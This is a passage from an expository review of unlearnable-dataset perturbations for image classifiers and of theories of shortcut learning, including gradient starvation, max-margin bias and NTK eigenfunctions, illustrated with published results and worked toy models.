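The patterns for images work the same way in two dimensions. The procedure fills the first two rows and columns with random noise, then slides a 3-by-3 window across the image and calculates the ninth value from the other eight. Each class has its own weights for each colour channel. Every image starts from different noise, so the patterns within a class differ, but they all follow the same local rule. The procedure then removes the random rows and columns and scales the pattern to length 1.

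A convolutional layer also slides small filters across a picture, so it can apply the matching filter directly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues prove that this filter gives zero on any pattern generated by the process it matches, and they set the weights of a small convolutional network by hand so that it classifies the patterns perfectly. They describe this network as having three layers, but a later paper of theirs counts two. The filter's entries add up to zero, so uniform areas of the photograph add nothing to its output.

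A linear model is much less able to learn these patterns because of how they are constructed. If a pattern obeys the rule, so does its negative, and the random starting noise makes both equally likely. Any weighted sum of pixels that is high for a pattern is equally low for its negative. The patterns of a class therefore average to zero, and no single direction in pixel space identifies the class.

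Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* by repeating the test of Yu and colleagues. A linear model fitted only 39.58% of the autoregressive perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean images. Some of that 39.58% may well be memorisation, since it is again accuracy on the data used for fitting. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on images with these perturbations had only 13.77% accuracy on clean test images, so perturbations don't have to be linearly separable to act as shortcuts.

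They also fitted linear models to the complete perturbed pictures, which is a fairer test, because a network never sees a perturbation on its own. The results were:

| Training images | Linear model fits: perturbations alone | Linear model fits: whole images | ResNet-18 on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 53.94% | 94.37% |
| Error-minimising noise | 100% | 100% | 24.56% |
| Adversarial perturbations | 100% | 62.40% | 7.96% |
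| NTGA | 100% | 31.48% | 40.78% |
| Synthetic blocks | 100% | 100% | 25.75% |
| Autoregressive patterns | 39.58% | 53.97% | 13.77% |

Adversarial perturbations are perfectly separable on their own, but a linear model can use little of that separability once they are added to a photograph. They still do more damage than error-minimising noise and the synthetic blocks, even though a linear model classifies whole images containing either of those without error. ResNet-18 therefore learns more from the adversarial images than a linear model could have found in the same data.

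### Separable patterns that fail

The blocks in the synthetic patterns are important. Yu and colleagues also tried patterns without blocks, in which each pixel value has its own coordinate. These patterns are just as separable, but test accuracy stayed high when they trained the classifier with random cropping and flipping. Most people who train image classifiers use such random changes to the training images, which are called data augmentation.

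The usual random crop on CIFAR-10 shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction. If the noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, a shift of even one pixel puts it out of line with the original, and the fixed weighted sum that detected it no longer works. If the noise is made of uniform 8-by-8 blocks, a sideways shift of two pixels leaves the noise value unchanged at three quarters of the pixels. Yu and colleagues suggest that the blocks help by introducing local correlation, which natural pictures also have.

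Linear separability is therefore not sufficient under ordinary training, but blocks aren't always needed either. In 2022, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gave all images of a class the same blockless random noise, of length 1, and trained a range of networks with standard cropping and flipping. The ten patterns, one for each class, are trivially separable. On clean test images, DenseNet scored 9.96% and ResNet-18 18.45%, but VGG-19 scored 81.98% and EfficientNet 86.89%. All the networks had the same training images, so separability can't explain why the noise worked on two of them and largely failed on the other two. Perhaps it worked on ResNet-18 here, unlike in Yu and colleagues' experiment, because it was identical across the class.

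The size of the pattern matters too. When the researchers halved the length of the class-wise noise to 0.5, the noise was still perfectly separable, but ResNet-18 recovered to 93.76% accuracy. With autoregressive patterns of the same reduced length, ResNet-18 reached only 14.28%. The researchers attribute the difference to the matching filter, which gives zero whether the autoregressive pattern is strong or weak.

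Autoregressive patterns also worked on all the networks the researchers tried, leaving accuracies between 9.24% and 19.66%. A vision transformer had the highest accuracy, and the researchers were surprised that the patterns worked on it at all, because they had designed them for convolution. However, this transformer cuts the picture into 4-by-4-pixel patches and begins by taking weighted sums within each patch. A 3-by-3 filter fits inside a patch, so the transformer may be able to use the same rule.

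Linear separability is best seen as one way for a pattern to be easy to learn. A planted pattern needs a simple rule that connects it to the label, in a form that the network's architecture can readily compute and that the training augmentations don't destroy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) likewise suggest describing effective perturbations as simple rather than linearly separable.

The explanation could again become circular if "simple" just means whatever the network happens to learn. The autoregressive patterns avoid this problem because their designers specified the filter in advance and predicted that networks would learn the patterns. Error-minimising and adversarial noise often have no such rule that could be specified beforehand, so simplicity explains less about why networks learn them.

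### Perturbations from a linear model alone

Linear models can't be the whole explanation, but they are enough to make very effective patterns. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, generate perturbations with a single linear classifier and no deep network. They first train the classifier on the clean images. They then keep its weights fixed and adjust each perturbation δ to reduce

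0.9 × (cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction on δ and the true label y) + 0.1 × (distance between its prediction on x − δ and an even spread over all classes).

The first term makes the linear classifier confidently assign the perturbation alone to class y. The second makes the altered picture uninformative to that classifier. After 30 small adjustments, each limited to 8/255 per pixel value, the method subtracts the perturbation from the picture. A network trained on the resulting pictures can learn to associate the negative of the frog pattern with the frog class.

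Generating the new method's perturbations for CIFAR-10 took 40.53 seconds. On the same hardware, error-minimising noise took about 27 minutes and adversarial perturbations about 11 hours. The synthetic blocks were faster, at 2.5 seconds. The new perturbations lowered ResNet-18's clean test accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%, and left four other networks between 14.05% and 20.32%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 72.70% to 2.11%.

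The first term accounts for almost all of the method's effect. Under cropping and flipping, ResNet-18 reached 90.71% on clean images with only the second term and 13.12% with only the first. Because the picture x doesn't appear in the first term, the procedure with that term alone pushes all frog pictures towards much the same pattern, and any differences come from the random starting values. The method therefore comes close to adding one shared pattern per class at nearly the full length of 1.74, which makes its success much less surprising.

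The new method also holds up well under augmentation. Liu and colleagues compared several methods when training included conversion to greyscale. Error-minimising noise lost its effect completely, with 89.15% clean test accuracy compared with 88.84% for clean training data. The synthetic blocks were nearly as harmless, at 82.79%. Both presumably depend heavily on colour. With the new method, accuracy was 17.01%. A shortcut that survives the usual crops and flips may therefore not survive a different augmentation.

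### Do unlearnable data make networks more linear?

Based on this method, Liu and colleagues propose that unlearnable data work by making a deep network behave more like a linear model, which reduces its capacity to learn anything complex about the pictures. They think this also holds for methods not designed with linear models in mind.

They measure linearity with a one-step adversarial attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attack calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value of a test image would increase the loss, then moves all the values by the same small amount, each in the direction that increases the loss. If the function is linear, moving further in that direction keeps increasing the loss, but if it is strongly curved, the increase may soon stop. They therefore treat a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of greater linearity.

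In the main comparison, one network trained on data in which half the images carried perturbations, and another trained on only the clean half, resampled to the same total size. Without an attack, the first network scored 89.73% and the second 87.69%. Under an attack with a step size of 1/255, they scored 45.33% and 59.69%. The perturbations therefore increased the drop by 16.4 percentage points. Liu and colleagues repeated this with seven other methods, including autoregressive patterns, and the drop increased every time, by 9.60 to 25.44 points at the same step size.

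The additional drop is clearly real at this proportion of perturbed data, but it is only indirect evidence of linearity. A one-step attack succeeds if the network's output changes in a straight line, but also if it changes steeply. Steepness is a very plausible explanation here, because these networks learned from data in which changes of a few brightness steps predict the label, which ought to make them sensitive to small changes in general. Liu and colleagues measured how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input along different directions, and found that training on their perturbed data increased the largest average response from 69.03 to 72.76 and the smallest from 0.334 to 0.799.

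A more direct test would compare the actual change in the output with the change the gradient predicts. One could also run an attack that recalculates the direction after every small step. Recalculating doesn't help against a truly linear network, so the size of the benefit would show how curved the network is.

The attack experiments also leave out the case that most needs explaining, a network trained entirely on perturbed images. Such a network classifies so few clean images correctly that an attack could hardly lower its accuracy, and Liu and colleagues only report attacks on networks trained with 10% to 90% perturbed data. These networks still classified most clean images correctly, so although they may be more linear than usual, the linearity evidently hadn't stopped them from learning to recognise the objects in the images.

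Results from actual linear models pose another difficulty. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10. These classifiers still got more than 30% of clean test images right, whereas deep networks fall to around 10%. If unlearnable data merely turned a deep network into something like a linear classifier, the network should also get about 30% right.

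Zhu and colleagues use this result to argue against the idea of linear shortcuts more generally. A linear shortcut doesn't harm a linear model most, though I would expect it to if ease of fitting were all that mattered.

 

The objection is weaker than it looks, because a linear model's score for a perturbed picture is the sum of its scores for the picture and the pattern. Removing the pattern leaves the picture's score intact, along with anything the weights have learned about the content. The content is also about eight times as large as the pattern, so a linear model is likely to learn something from it early. A deep network, by contrast, can amplify a faint pattern from layer to layer until it dominates the answer. The result of Zhu and colleagues therefore suggests that depth makes a linear pattern more harmful, and is compatible with the pattern being a shortcut.

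Their own explanation uses the mutual information between the features that a trained network computes from a clean picture and those it computes from the perturbed version. The estimate is 0.71 for a network trained on clean data and between 0.50 and 0.64 for nine unlearnable datasets. Larger reductions in mutual information tend to go with larger drops in accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.78), but there are exceptions. One method with a value of 0.61 lowers accuracy to 11.25%, while autoregressive patterns, with a value of 0.56, lower it only to 17.41%.

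Low mutual information also seems more a description of the failure than a cause. If a network relies on the pattern and ignores the picture, its features will change when the pattern disappears, but this doesn't explain why the network came to rely on the pattern. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) instead looks for the explanation in the loss landscape, meaning how the loss varies as the weights change during training. No single account is generally accepted.

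### Why the same method scores differently

Results for the same method vary a good deal between papers, even with the same network and pictures. ResNet-18 trained on the synthetic blocks scored 13.54% in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, 25.75% in those of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues in 2023, and 23.92% in those of Liu and colleagues. For adversarial perturbations, the same three groups report 6.25%, 7.96% and 19.11% respectively, and Zhu and colleagues report 11.21%.

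Some of this comes from the size of the perturbations. Yu and colleagues scaled the blocks to a length of about 1.30, while Liu and colleagues used a length of 1. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2022) limited every method to length 1 to make the comparison fair, and ResNet-18 then reached 16.84% accuracy with adversarial perturbations. A limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows lengths up to 1.74, so a ranking under one kind of limit may not hold under the other kind.

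The training procedure also matters. Yu and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the data and cut the step size sharply at two points, while the 2023 experiments used 60 passes and reduced it gradually. Augmentation can shift the results in either direction. In tests by Liu and colleagues, adding crops and flips lowered the figure for adversarial perturbations from 35.90% to 19.11% but raised the figure for synthetic blocks from 16.06% to 23.92%.

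Results differ even between runs of what appears to be the same experiment. Liu and colleagues report 12.77%, 12.87% and 15.98% in different places for their own method with the same network, data, augmentation and balance between the two terms. A three-point difference between two methods therefore means little unless someone has repeated the training several times.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good score. Liu and colleagues point out that some aim for the lowest possible accuracy and others for an accuracy close to chance. Yu and colleagues measured 6.25% for adversarial perturbations and 13.54% for their own blocks. The perturbations are clearly better by the first standard but slightly worse by the second, since they are 3.75 points from chance and the blocks are 3.54 points away. Liu and colleagues prefer the second standard because a network can score below chance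 by systematically confusing one class with another, which requires having learned something about the pictures.

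## How the feature learned first stops the others from being learned

A network picks up a planted pattern early because the pattern is easy to learn. That alone doesn't explain why the network still makes so little use of the object at the end of training, even though the object was in every picture. The loss is a large part of the reason, because an example hardly changes any of the weights once the network classifies it correctly and confidently.

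### The pull of one example

Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a network that gives each picture x a score f(x), positive for one class and negative for the other. Here the margin of an example means m = y × f(x), which is positive if the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. With two classes, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss,

ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

Each step of gradient descent changes a weight w in proportion to

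−∂ℓ/∂w = σ(−m) × ∂m/∂w, where σ(−m) = 1/(1 + e^m).

The factor ∂m/∂w measures how much this weight affects the margin, so it differs from weight to weight. σ(−m) is the same for every weight and can be thought of as the example's pull on the network. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6. With more than two classes, one minus the probability of the correct class plays much the same role.

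Suppose the coloured square alone gives every frog picture a margin of 6. A picture's pull on the weights depends only on its total margin, so these pictures now move the weights that could detect a frog's shape about 200 times less than at the start, an effect called gradient starvation.

But the pull also multiplies the gradient for the square's own weights, so learning from these pictures slows down for both features. How much the network relies on each feature therefore depends on how well it had learned each one before the slowdown, not on starvation alone.

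### Two features in two small models

In a made-up dataset, every training example has a shortcut feature with the value 3y and a core feature with the value y. Both determine the label perfectly, but the shortcut is three times as strong. The model multiplies the shortcut by a weight a and the core feature by a weight c, so the margin is m = 3a + c on every example.

In a linear model, a and c are the parameters that training adjusts, and both start at zero. Each step raises a in proportion to 3σ(−m) and c in proportion to σ(−m), so a is always three times c. The shortcut contributes 3a = 9c to the margin and the core feature contributes c. This ratio of 9 to 1 holds from the first step onward, however long training lasts.

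The other model has two layers and is "diagonal", meaning that each feature has its own separate path. Each weight is the square of an adjustable number: a = p² and c = q². The gradient for p now contains a factor of p, and the gradient for q a factor of q, so a weight grows faster the larger it already is. The logarithm of a rises three times as fast as the logarithm of c. If both weights start at 0.01, then at every later moment

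a/0.01 = (c/0.01)³.

When a reaches 2, it has grown 200-fold. The core weight has grown only by a factor of the cube root of 200, about 5.8, to 0.058. The shares are now about 103 to 1, and the pull has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.0023.

Now remove the shortcut from the test examples, when both models have reached the same training margin of 6.06. Both core weights are positive, so both models still classify every example correctly. But real test pictures also contain other things that raise or lower the score. If these add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the two models give very different results:

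| At a training margin of 6.06 | Linear model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut's contribution | 5.45 | 6.00 |
| Core feature's contribution | 0.61 | 0.058 |
| Accuracy without the shortcut | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with noise in the score | 98% | 58% |

Longer training would not raise the two-layer model's core weight to 0.61, because the shortcut weight would also have to reach about 2,200. The margin would then be over 6,000, and the gradient would have vanished long before that.

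The pull is equally weak in both models, so starvation alone does not necessarily make accuracy collapse. Depth greatly widened the gap between the features, and the gap led to errors when there was noise.

### Size, frequency and depth

In the paper with the brightened dogs, Tachet des Combes and colleagues also worked out how fast a network with one hidden layer learns. They assume that all examples of a class are identical and that no hidden unit responds to both classes. The times t₁ and t₂ that the network needs to reach a given confidence on each class then satisfy approximately

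t₂/t₁ = (‖x₁‖/‖x₂‖) × (p₁/p₂),

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and p is the class's share of the data. If the inputs of class 1 are twice as long and make up three quarters of the data, the network learns class 1 six times sooner.

For a network with N layers of weights, they find that the score u of a class grows at the rate

N × ‖x‖^(2/N) × u^(2−2/N) × σ(−u).

With one layer, the factor in u disappears, as in the linear model above. With two layers, growth is proportional to u, and with many layers it is nearly proportional to u². The exponent on ‖x‖ shrinks as layers are added. Depth therefore weakens the direct effect of a feature's strength but increases the advantage of whichever feature is already ahead.

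Their theorem about starvation concerns two features that occur in only one of the two classes. Every example of that class has the common feature, and a fraction λ of them also has the rare one. They prove that the rare feature contributes at most λ times as much to the score as the common one. If λ is 0.1 and the common feature alone makes the network 99.99% confident, the network is at most 72% confident on an example with only the rare feature. If λ is 0.01, it is at most 52% confident.

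The network still classifies such an example correctly. The proof by Tachet des Combes and colleagues shows that the rare feature's weight is positive, so the network gives the right answer with confidence above 50%. Their conclusion that the network cannot classify the example is therefore too strong. As with the core feature in the two-layer model, errors appear only when something else disturbs the score. The bound is also uninformative when λ is 1, as it is for a planted square and a frog that appear together in every frog picture.

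### Two moons with a small gap

One feature can displace another even when neither is rare. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, a narrow gap opened between the classes along the horizontal axis. The network then put a nearly straight boundary through the gap and ignored the vertical coordinate, although the boundary ran very close to many of the points.

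This didn't change with longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout, batch normalisation, another optimiser or another architecture. The result is a good small model of a planted shortcut, because the researchers changed almost nothing about the data except how easily a network could classify the examples from one coordinate.

Pezeshki and colleagues treat a very wide network as a linear function of its weights. They decompose the network's representation of the training data into independent directions, which they call features. Each feature has a strength, and the trained network has a response to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the trained network's response to feature 2. They prove that this happens under cross-entropy with weight decay when there are two features that differ in strength and overlap slightly.

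By this criterion, starvation can be mild. If the linear model from the worked example is trained with weight decay, its core weight settles at a value proportional to the pull σ(−m). A stronger shortcut increases m and so lowers that value. The shortcut therefore starves the core feature even in the model that kept 98% accuracy. The directions in the theory also need not be features a person would name. In the worked example, the shortcut and the core feature always occur in the same proportion, so the decomposition would give only one direction, a three-to-one mixture of the two.

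To reduce starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the score itself:

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2) × f(x)².

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The pull becomes σ(−m) − λm, which reaches zero at a moderate margin, about 1.6 if λ is 0.1. Beyond that point the pull is negative, so training on the example lowers its margin. With this penalty, the network learned a curved boundary for the crescents even when the gap was there.

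The researchers also tested the penalty, spectral decoupling, on coloured digits. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. The researchers had made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the highest possible accuracy was 75%, and a network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%.

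The penalised network still used colour. On blank pictures with the colours reversed, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so the shape could outweigh the colour when both were present. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the test environment, so they describe the results as only a probe.

Spectral decoupling would not help in the worked example. All the training examples there have the same margin, so the penalty would only stop training at a margin of 1.6, and the shares in the linear model would still be 9 to 1. The penalty can shift reliance to the core feature only if the shortcut gives some training examples larger margins than others, which a planted pattern that is equally strong in every image does not do. Colour does this in the digits because it is wrong for some of them. The horizontal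 coordinate presumably does it in the crescents because some points are much closer to the gap.

### A core feature that combines two inputs

The diagonal model is artificial, because hidden units in real networks mix features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses an ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained in the usual way on the logistic loss. Each example is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as XOR. Neither value alone helps predict the label. The third value, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

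At the beginning, the weights for both features grow by about the same factor at each step. The shortcut weights also get a constant extra push, and the corresponding push for XOR is smaller by a factor of about √d. LaBonte and Muthukumar stress that the shortcut only gets a head start during this period and does not suppress anything. Suppression begins once the shortcut has produced a large average margin γ. The limit on how fast the XOR weights can grow then contains the factor e^(−γ), so it falls as the margin grows.

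They prove that, if λ is small enough, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong. This happens after roughly as many training examples as it would take to learn XOR without a shortcut. This is the clearest theoretical case of starvation because it compares the same learning problem with and without the planted feature.

Exceptions can undo the suppression. If λ stays fixed, the shortcut weights stop growing once the margin they produce reaches log((1−λ)/λ), because the few exceptions then pull as hard in one direction as all the other examples do in the other. In a simplified version with a single hidden unit, the XOR weight then grows at the rate

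2λ(1−λ) × log((1−λ)/λ).

The growth rate is 0.41 if a quarter of the examples are exceptions, but 0.014 if one in a thousand is. In simulations with enough exceptions, several hidden units switched to XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. The growth rate approaches zero as λ does, and a shortcut planted in every image has no exceptions.

### What the neural tangent kernel measures

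A strong feature was easy to identify in these examples, because it was a number three times as large or a single input instead of two. For a real network, researchers use the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one picture affects the network's answers on others. One computes it as follows:

1. For a picture x, find how much a small change in each weight would change the score. This gives a list with one number per weight.
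2. Do the same for another picture x′. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The result, k(x, x′), is large if a training step on x′ also changes the score of x a lot.
3. Put the results for all pairs of training pictures in a square table K.
4. Find the eigenvectors of K. Each is a list with one value per picture that K merely stretches or shrinks, and the factor by which it does so is the eigenvalue.

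An eigenvector is a pattern of answers across the training pictures, such as +1 for those with a red square and −1 for those with a blue one. If the loss is the squared error, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the step size and t the number of steps. Suppose one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another. When the network has removed 90% of the error along the first, 79% of the error along the second remains.

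The table K normally changes during training because the weights do. In an infinitely wide network with suitable starting weights, each weight moves so little that K stays constant, and K then determines the whole course of training.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, apply this to a linear network and to data that form clusters. For example, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land would be large clusters, and birds on the wrong background small ones. They define the network's features as eigenfunctions, which extend the eigenvectors to pictures outside the training set. For a linear network, each eigenfunction reads the picture along one fixed direction. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to each other, the direction of cluster k has the eigenvalue

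v + π_k × ‖μ_k‖²,

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, μ_k its centre and v the average variance within clusters. Directions that belong to large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. Since most of the data follow the shortcut, these are the shortcut directions.

Speed would not matter much if the other directions caught up later. But Lim and colleagues also show that the large clusters keep more influence in the finished network, which gives the direction of cluster k a weight of size

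π_k‖μ_k‖ / (v + π_k‖μ_k‖²).

Suppose two clusters have centres of length 1 and contain 45% and 5% of the data. If the variance v is 1, their weights are 0.31 and 0.048, so the larger cluster has more than six times the influence. If v is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, and the advantage nearly disappears. Noise therefore matters in this account too, but here the noise is variation among the training pictures, and it affects the weights themselves.

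To test this beyond linear networks, Lim and colleagues computed how well a labelling matches the top eigenvectors of a network's actual kernel, which they call its availability. (Hermann and colleagues had earlier studied availability with synthetic data.) In a pretrained ResNet-18 trained on bird photographs and on celebrity faces, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels. But Lim and colleagues had found these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, so the comparison is partly circular. A test on digits with a patch in the corner was cleaner, because they set the strength of the shortcut themselves. When they enlarged the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, its availability rose.

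Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their paper on evolutionary game theory, using the kernel of a two-layer network. If shortcut features determine the leading directions of the data, networks tend to learn them very quickly, and added noise can overwhelm core features that lie outside those directions.

These accounts fit shortcuts with exceptions better than shortcuts without them. If a planted pattern matches the label in every training image, the shortcut labels and the true labels are identical, so their availability is the same by definition. Comparing their availability therefore does not show whether the network will use the pattern or the object.

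### Large margins as a rival explanation

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the order of learning describes only early training and leaves unexplained why the network doesn't later come to rely on a more predictive core feature. They instead study the solution that training ends with.

If a linear rule can separate the classes, the logistic loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the weights keep growing during training. Their direction converges to that of the max-margin solution, which is the weight vector with the smallest norm that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

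In the worked example, this solution is a = 0.3 and c = 0.1, which again gives shares of 9 to 1. For the two-layer model, the length to minimise is that of the underlying numbers p and q, and the shortest solution uses only the shortcut, so the shares become more unequal as training continues. Starvation and the bias toward large margins agree here, with starvation describing how training proceeds and the bias describing the solution it approaches.

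Puli and colleagues' own example includes exceptions and noise. The shortcut has strength 10 and matches the label in 90% of the training examples. The core feature has strength 1 and always matches the label. Another 298 inputs are noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. The model classified all the training examples correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples, even though the core feature alone was enough to classify both sets perfectly.

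This happens because using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions can take a smaller sum of squared weights than using the core feature. Suppose there are ten exceptions and 1,000 noise inputs. Using only the core feature takes a weight of 1, which gives a sum of 1. The shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, which gives 0.01, but it misclassifies the exceptions. The model can correct these with small weights on the noise inputs, which add about 0.04 and bring the sum to roughly 0.05, or slightly more after allowing for their effect on the other examples. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the shortcut is strong, the exceptions are few and there are enough noise inputs. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

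Their remedy is to aim for equal margins. In their example, with fewer inputs than training examples, only a model that uses the core feature alone can give every training example exactly the same margin. They tested four losses that discourage overly large margins, including spectral decoupling. The test data were birds on matching or mismatching backgrounds (Waterbirds), celebrity faces classified by hair colour, where gender is the shortcut (CelebA), and online comments. They measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst, such as waterbirds on land. Compared with ordinary training, the four losses raised this accuracy from 70.8% to 76–81% on the birds, from 72.8% to 79–83% on the faces and from 60.1% to 68–70% on the comments. The figures for the four losses are averages over only two runs each.

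The size of the benefit depends heavily on the baseline. On the same faces, Pezeshki and colleagues had reported an increase from 40.35% to 83.24% with a variant of spectral decoupling. Puli and colleagues reached 81.4% with their new losses, but their ordinary training already reached 72.8%. They had tuned its step size and weight decay, which alone can change the result by more than 20 points. They suggest that large values of both keep margins from growing and so have a similar effect to the new losses.

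The max-margin argument also extends to nonlinear networks. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) consider data in which one input separates the classes linearly, with a single threshold, and any number of others separate them only with a nonlinear rule. The inputs must be independent of each other given the class. They prove that if training converges and some technical conditions hold, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends up depending only on the linear input. Its hidden units are then of two kinds, one for each class, and both respond only to that input.

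This generalises Shah and colleagues' finding about linear and slab features. It also shows that a nonlinear network can prefer large margins without combining all the evidence, because what counts as a large margin depends on how the network's weights produce its score.

### When the margin is under control

Lim and colleagues show that even a strong penalty on margins need not remove the preference for shortcuts, so maximising margins is not its only cause. As the penalty in spectral decoupling grows without limit, the relative weights of the features in a linear network approach those from training with squared error. Squared error penalises a score for being too high as well as too low, so it doesn't reward ever larger margins, but in their clustered data it still gives the large clusters more influence. In a small experiment with four clusters and a two-layer network, strengthening the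 penalty moved the decision boundary under cross-entropy towards the squared-error boundary, but it stayed tilted in favour of the shortcut.

This result and the proof that equal margins require the core feature assume different data, so they need not conflict. In the example of Puli and colleagues, the core feature has the same strength in every picture, so a linear model can give all pictures the same margin. Minimising squared error would also give this solution, with no error left. In the clusters of Lim and colleagues, every picture deviates from its cluster's centre, so no linear model can make all the margins equal, and the best compromise favours the clusters that contain most of the data. Photographs of frogs vary a great deal, so the assumption of Lim and colleagues is more realistic here. The bias toward large margins is therefore one cause of the preference for shortcuts, and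 controlling it should help only partly.

### How far the proofs reach

Each proof covers a much simpler network than the ones in the experiments with planted features:

| Theory | Network in the proof | Data in the proof | Tests beyond the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tachet des Combes and colleagues | One hidden layer, no unit active for both classes | Identical examples within a class, or one common and one rare feature | A deep network on brightened and darkened photographs |
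| Pezeshki and colleagues | Infinitely wide, constant kernel | Two classes, two slightly overlapping features | Convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 on faces |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | One hidden layer, finite width | Values of ±1, XOR core feature, very few exceptions | Simulations with 100 inputs and up to 50 hidden units |
| Puli and colleagues | Linear | Perfect linear core feature, some exceptions to the shortcut | Photographs and online comments |
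| Morwani and colleagues | One hidden layer, infinitely wide | Inputs independent within each class | A small network on top of a frozen ResNet-50 |
| Lim and colleagues | Linear, infinitely wide for the result on speed | Clusters with normally distributed variation, squared error | Pretrained ResNet-18 on birds and faces |

Morwani and colleagues ran a test similar to the shuffling of digits and vehicles. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on the 2,048 values that a frozen ResNet-50 computes from each photograph, and looked for a few directions among those values that determine the trained network's answer. For a two-class set of ordinary photographs, one direction was enough. The network's accuracy was 93.05%, and it fell only to 89.94% when they replaced everything outside that direction with values from another picture. When they replaced only that direction, accuracy fell to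 49.53%. A new network that could not use the direction still classified well, so the values also contained useful information outside it.

This confirms that the small network did not use most of the information available to it. But one direction in the output of a ResNet-50 can summarise a lot about an object, including its shape, so the result doesn't show that the direction was a shortcut.

Improvements from spectral decoupling also don't settle the mechanism, because both the starvation account and the margin account predict them. Puli and colleagues point out that the penalty also works in their linear example, where a key assumption of the starvation theory fails. A more decisive experiment would train a ResNet-18 on planted patterns and record each image's pull and how much the image moves the weights that respond to the object. After the network had learned the pattern, the experimenter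 would artificially restore the pull. If starvation is the main obstacle, the network should then begin to learn the object. If the network only strengthens its response to the pattern, the head start and the architecture matter more.

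## Why test accuracy falls to chance, and sometimes below

A network that relies on a planted pattern has to classify clean test images without it, and its accuracy can fall below chance. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of noise, all within the usual limit of 8/255. Accuracy on clean test images was 94.56% without noise, 90.52% with random noise, 19.85% with error-minimising noise and 6.25% with adversarial perturbations, compared with 10% for guessing.

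The random noise only made learning slightly harder. A score near 10% means that the network's answers are almost unrelated to the object in the picture. A score clearly below 10% is stranger, because a network can do worse than guessing only if its answers depend on the object in the wrong way.

The CIFAR-10 test set contains 1,000 images of each of its ten classes. A network that always answers "bird" therefore gets 1,000 of the 10,000 images right and scores exactly 10%. A network that answers "bird" for half the images, "automobile" for 30% and "truck" for 20%, regardless of what they show, also scores about 10%, because it gets about 500 birds, 300 automobiles and 200 trucks right.

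Random guessing on 10,000 images gives scores that vary around 10%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The 13.54% that Yu and colleagues measured with their synthetic blocks is about twelve standard deviations above chance, and 6.25% is about as far below it. "Falls to chance" is therefore only approximate, and the classifier usually retains a little information about the object.

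The baseline also depends on the test set. Yu and colleagues measured 8.0% accuracy for the same network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Some digits are much more common than others in SVHN, so a network that always predicted one of the rarer digits could score about 8% without any systematic confusion.

### Ten scores without the pattern

The table shows a made-up network's scores for one picture of a frog. The offset is the part of a class's score that is the same for every picture, and the content column is what the animal and its surroundings add. The planted pattern adds 9 to the frog score.

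| Class | Offset | Content | Total with pattern | Total without pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Automobile | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cat | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deer | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Dog | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Frog | −0.2 | 0.3 | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| Horse | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ship | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
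| Truck | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

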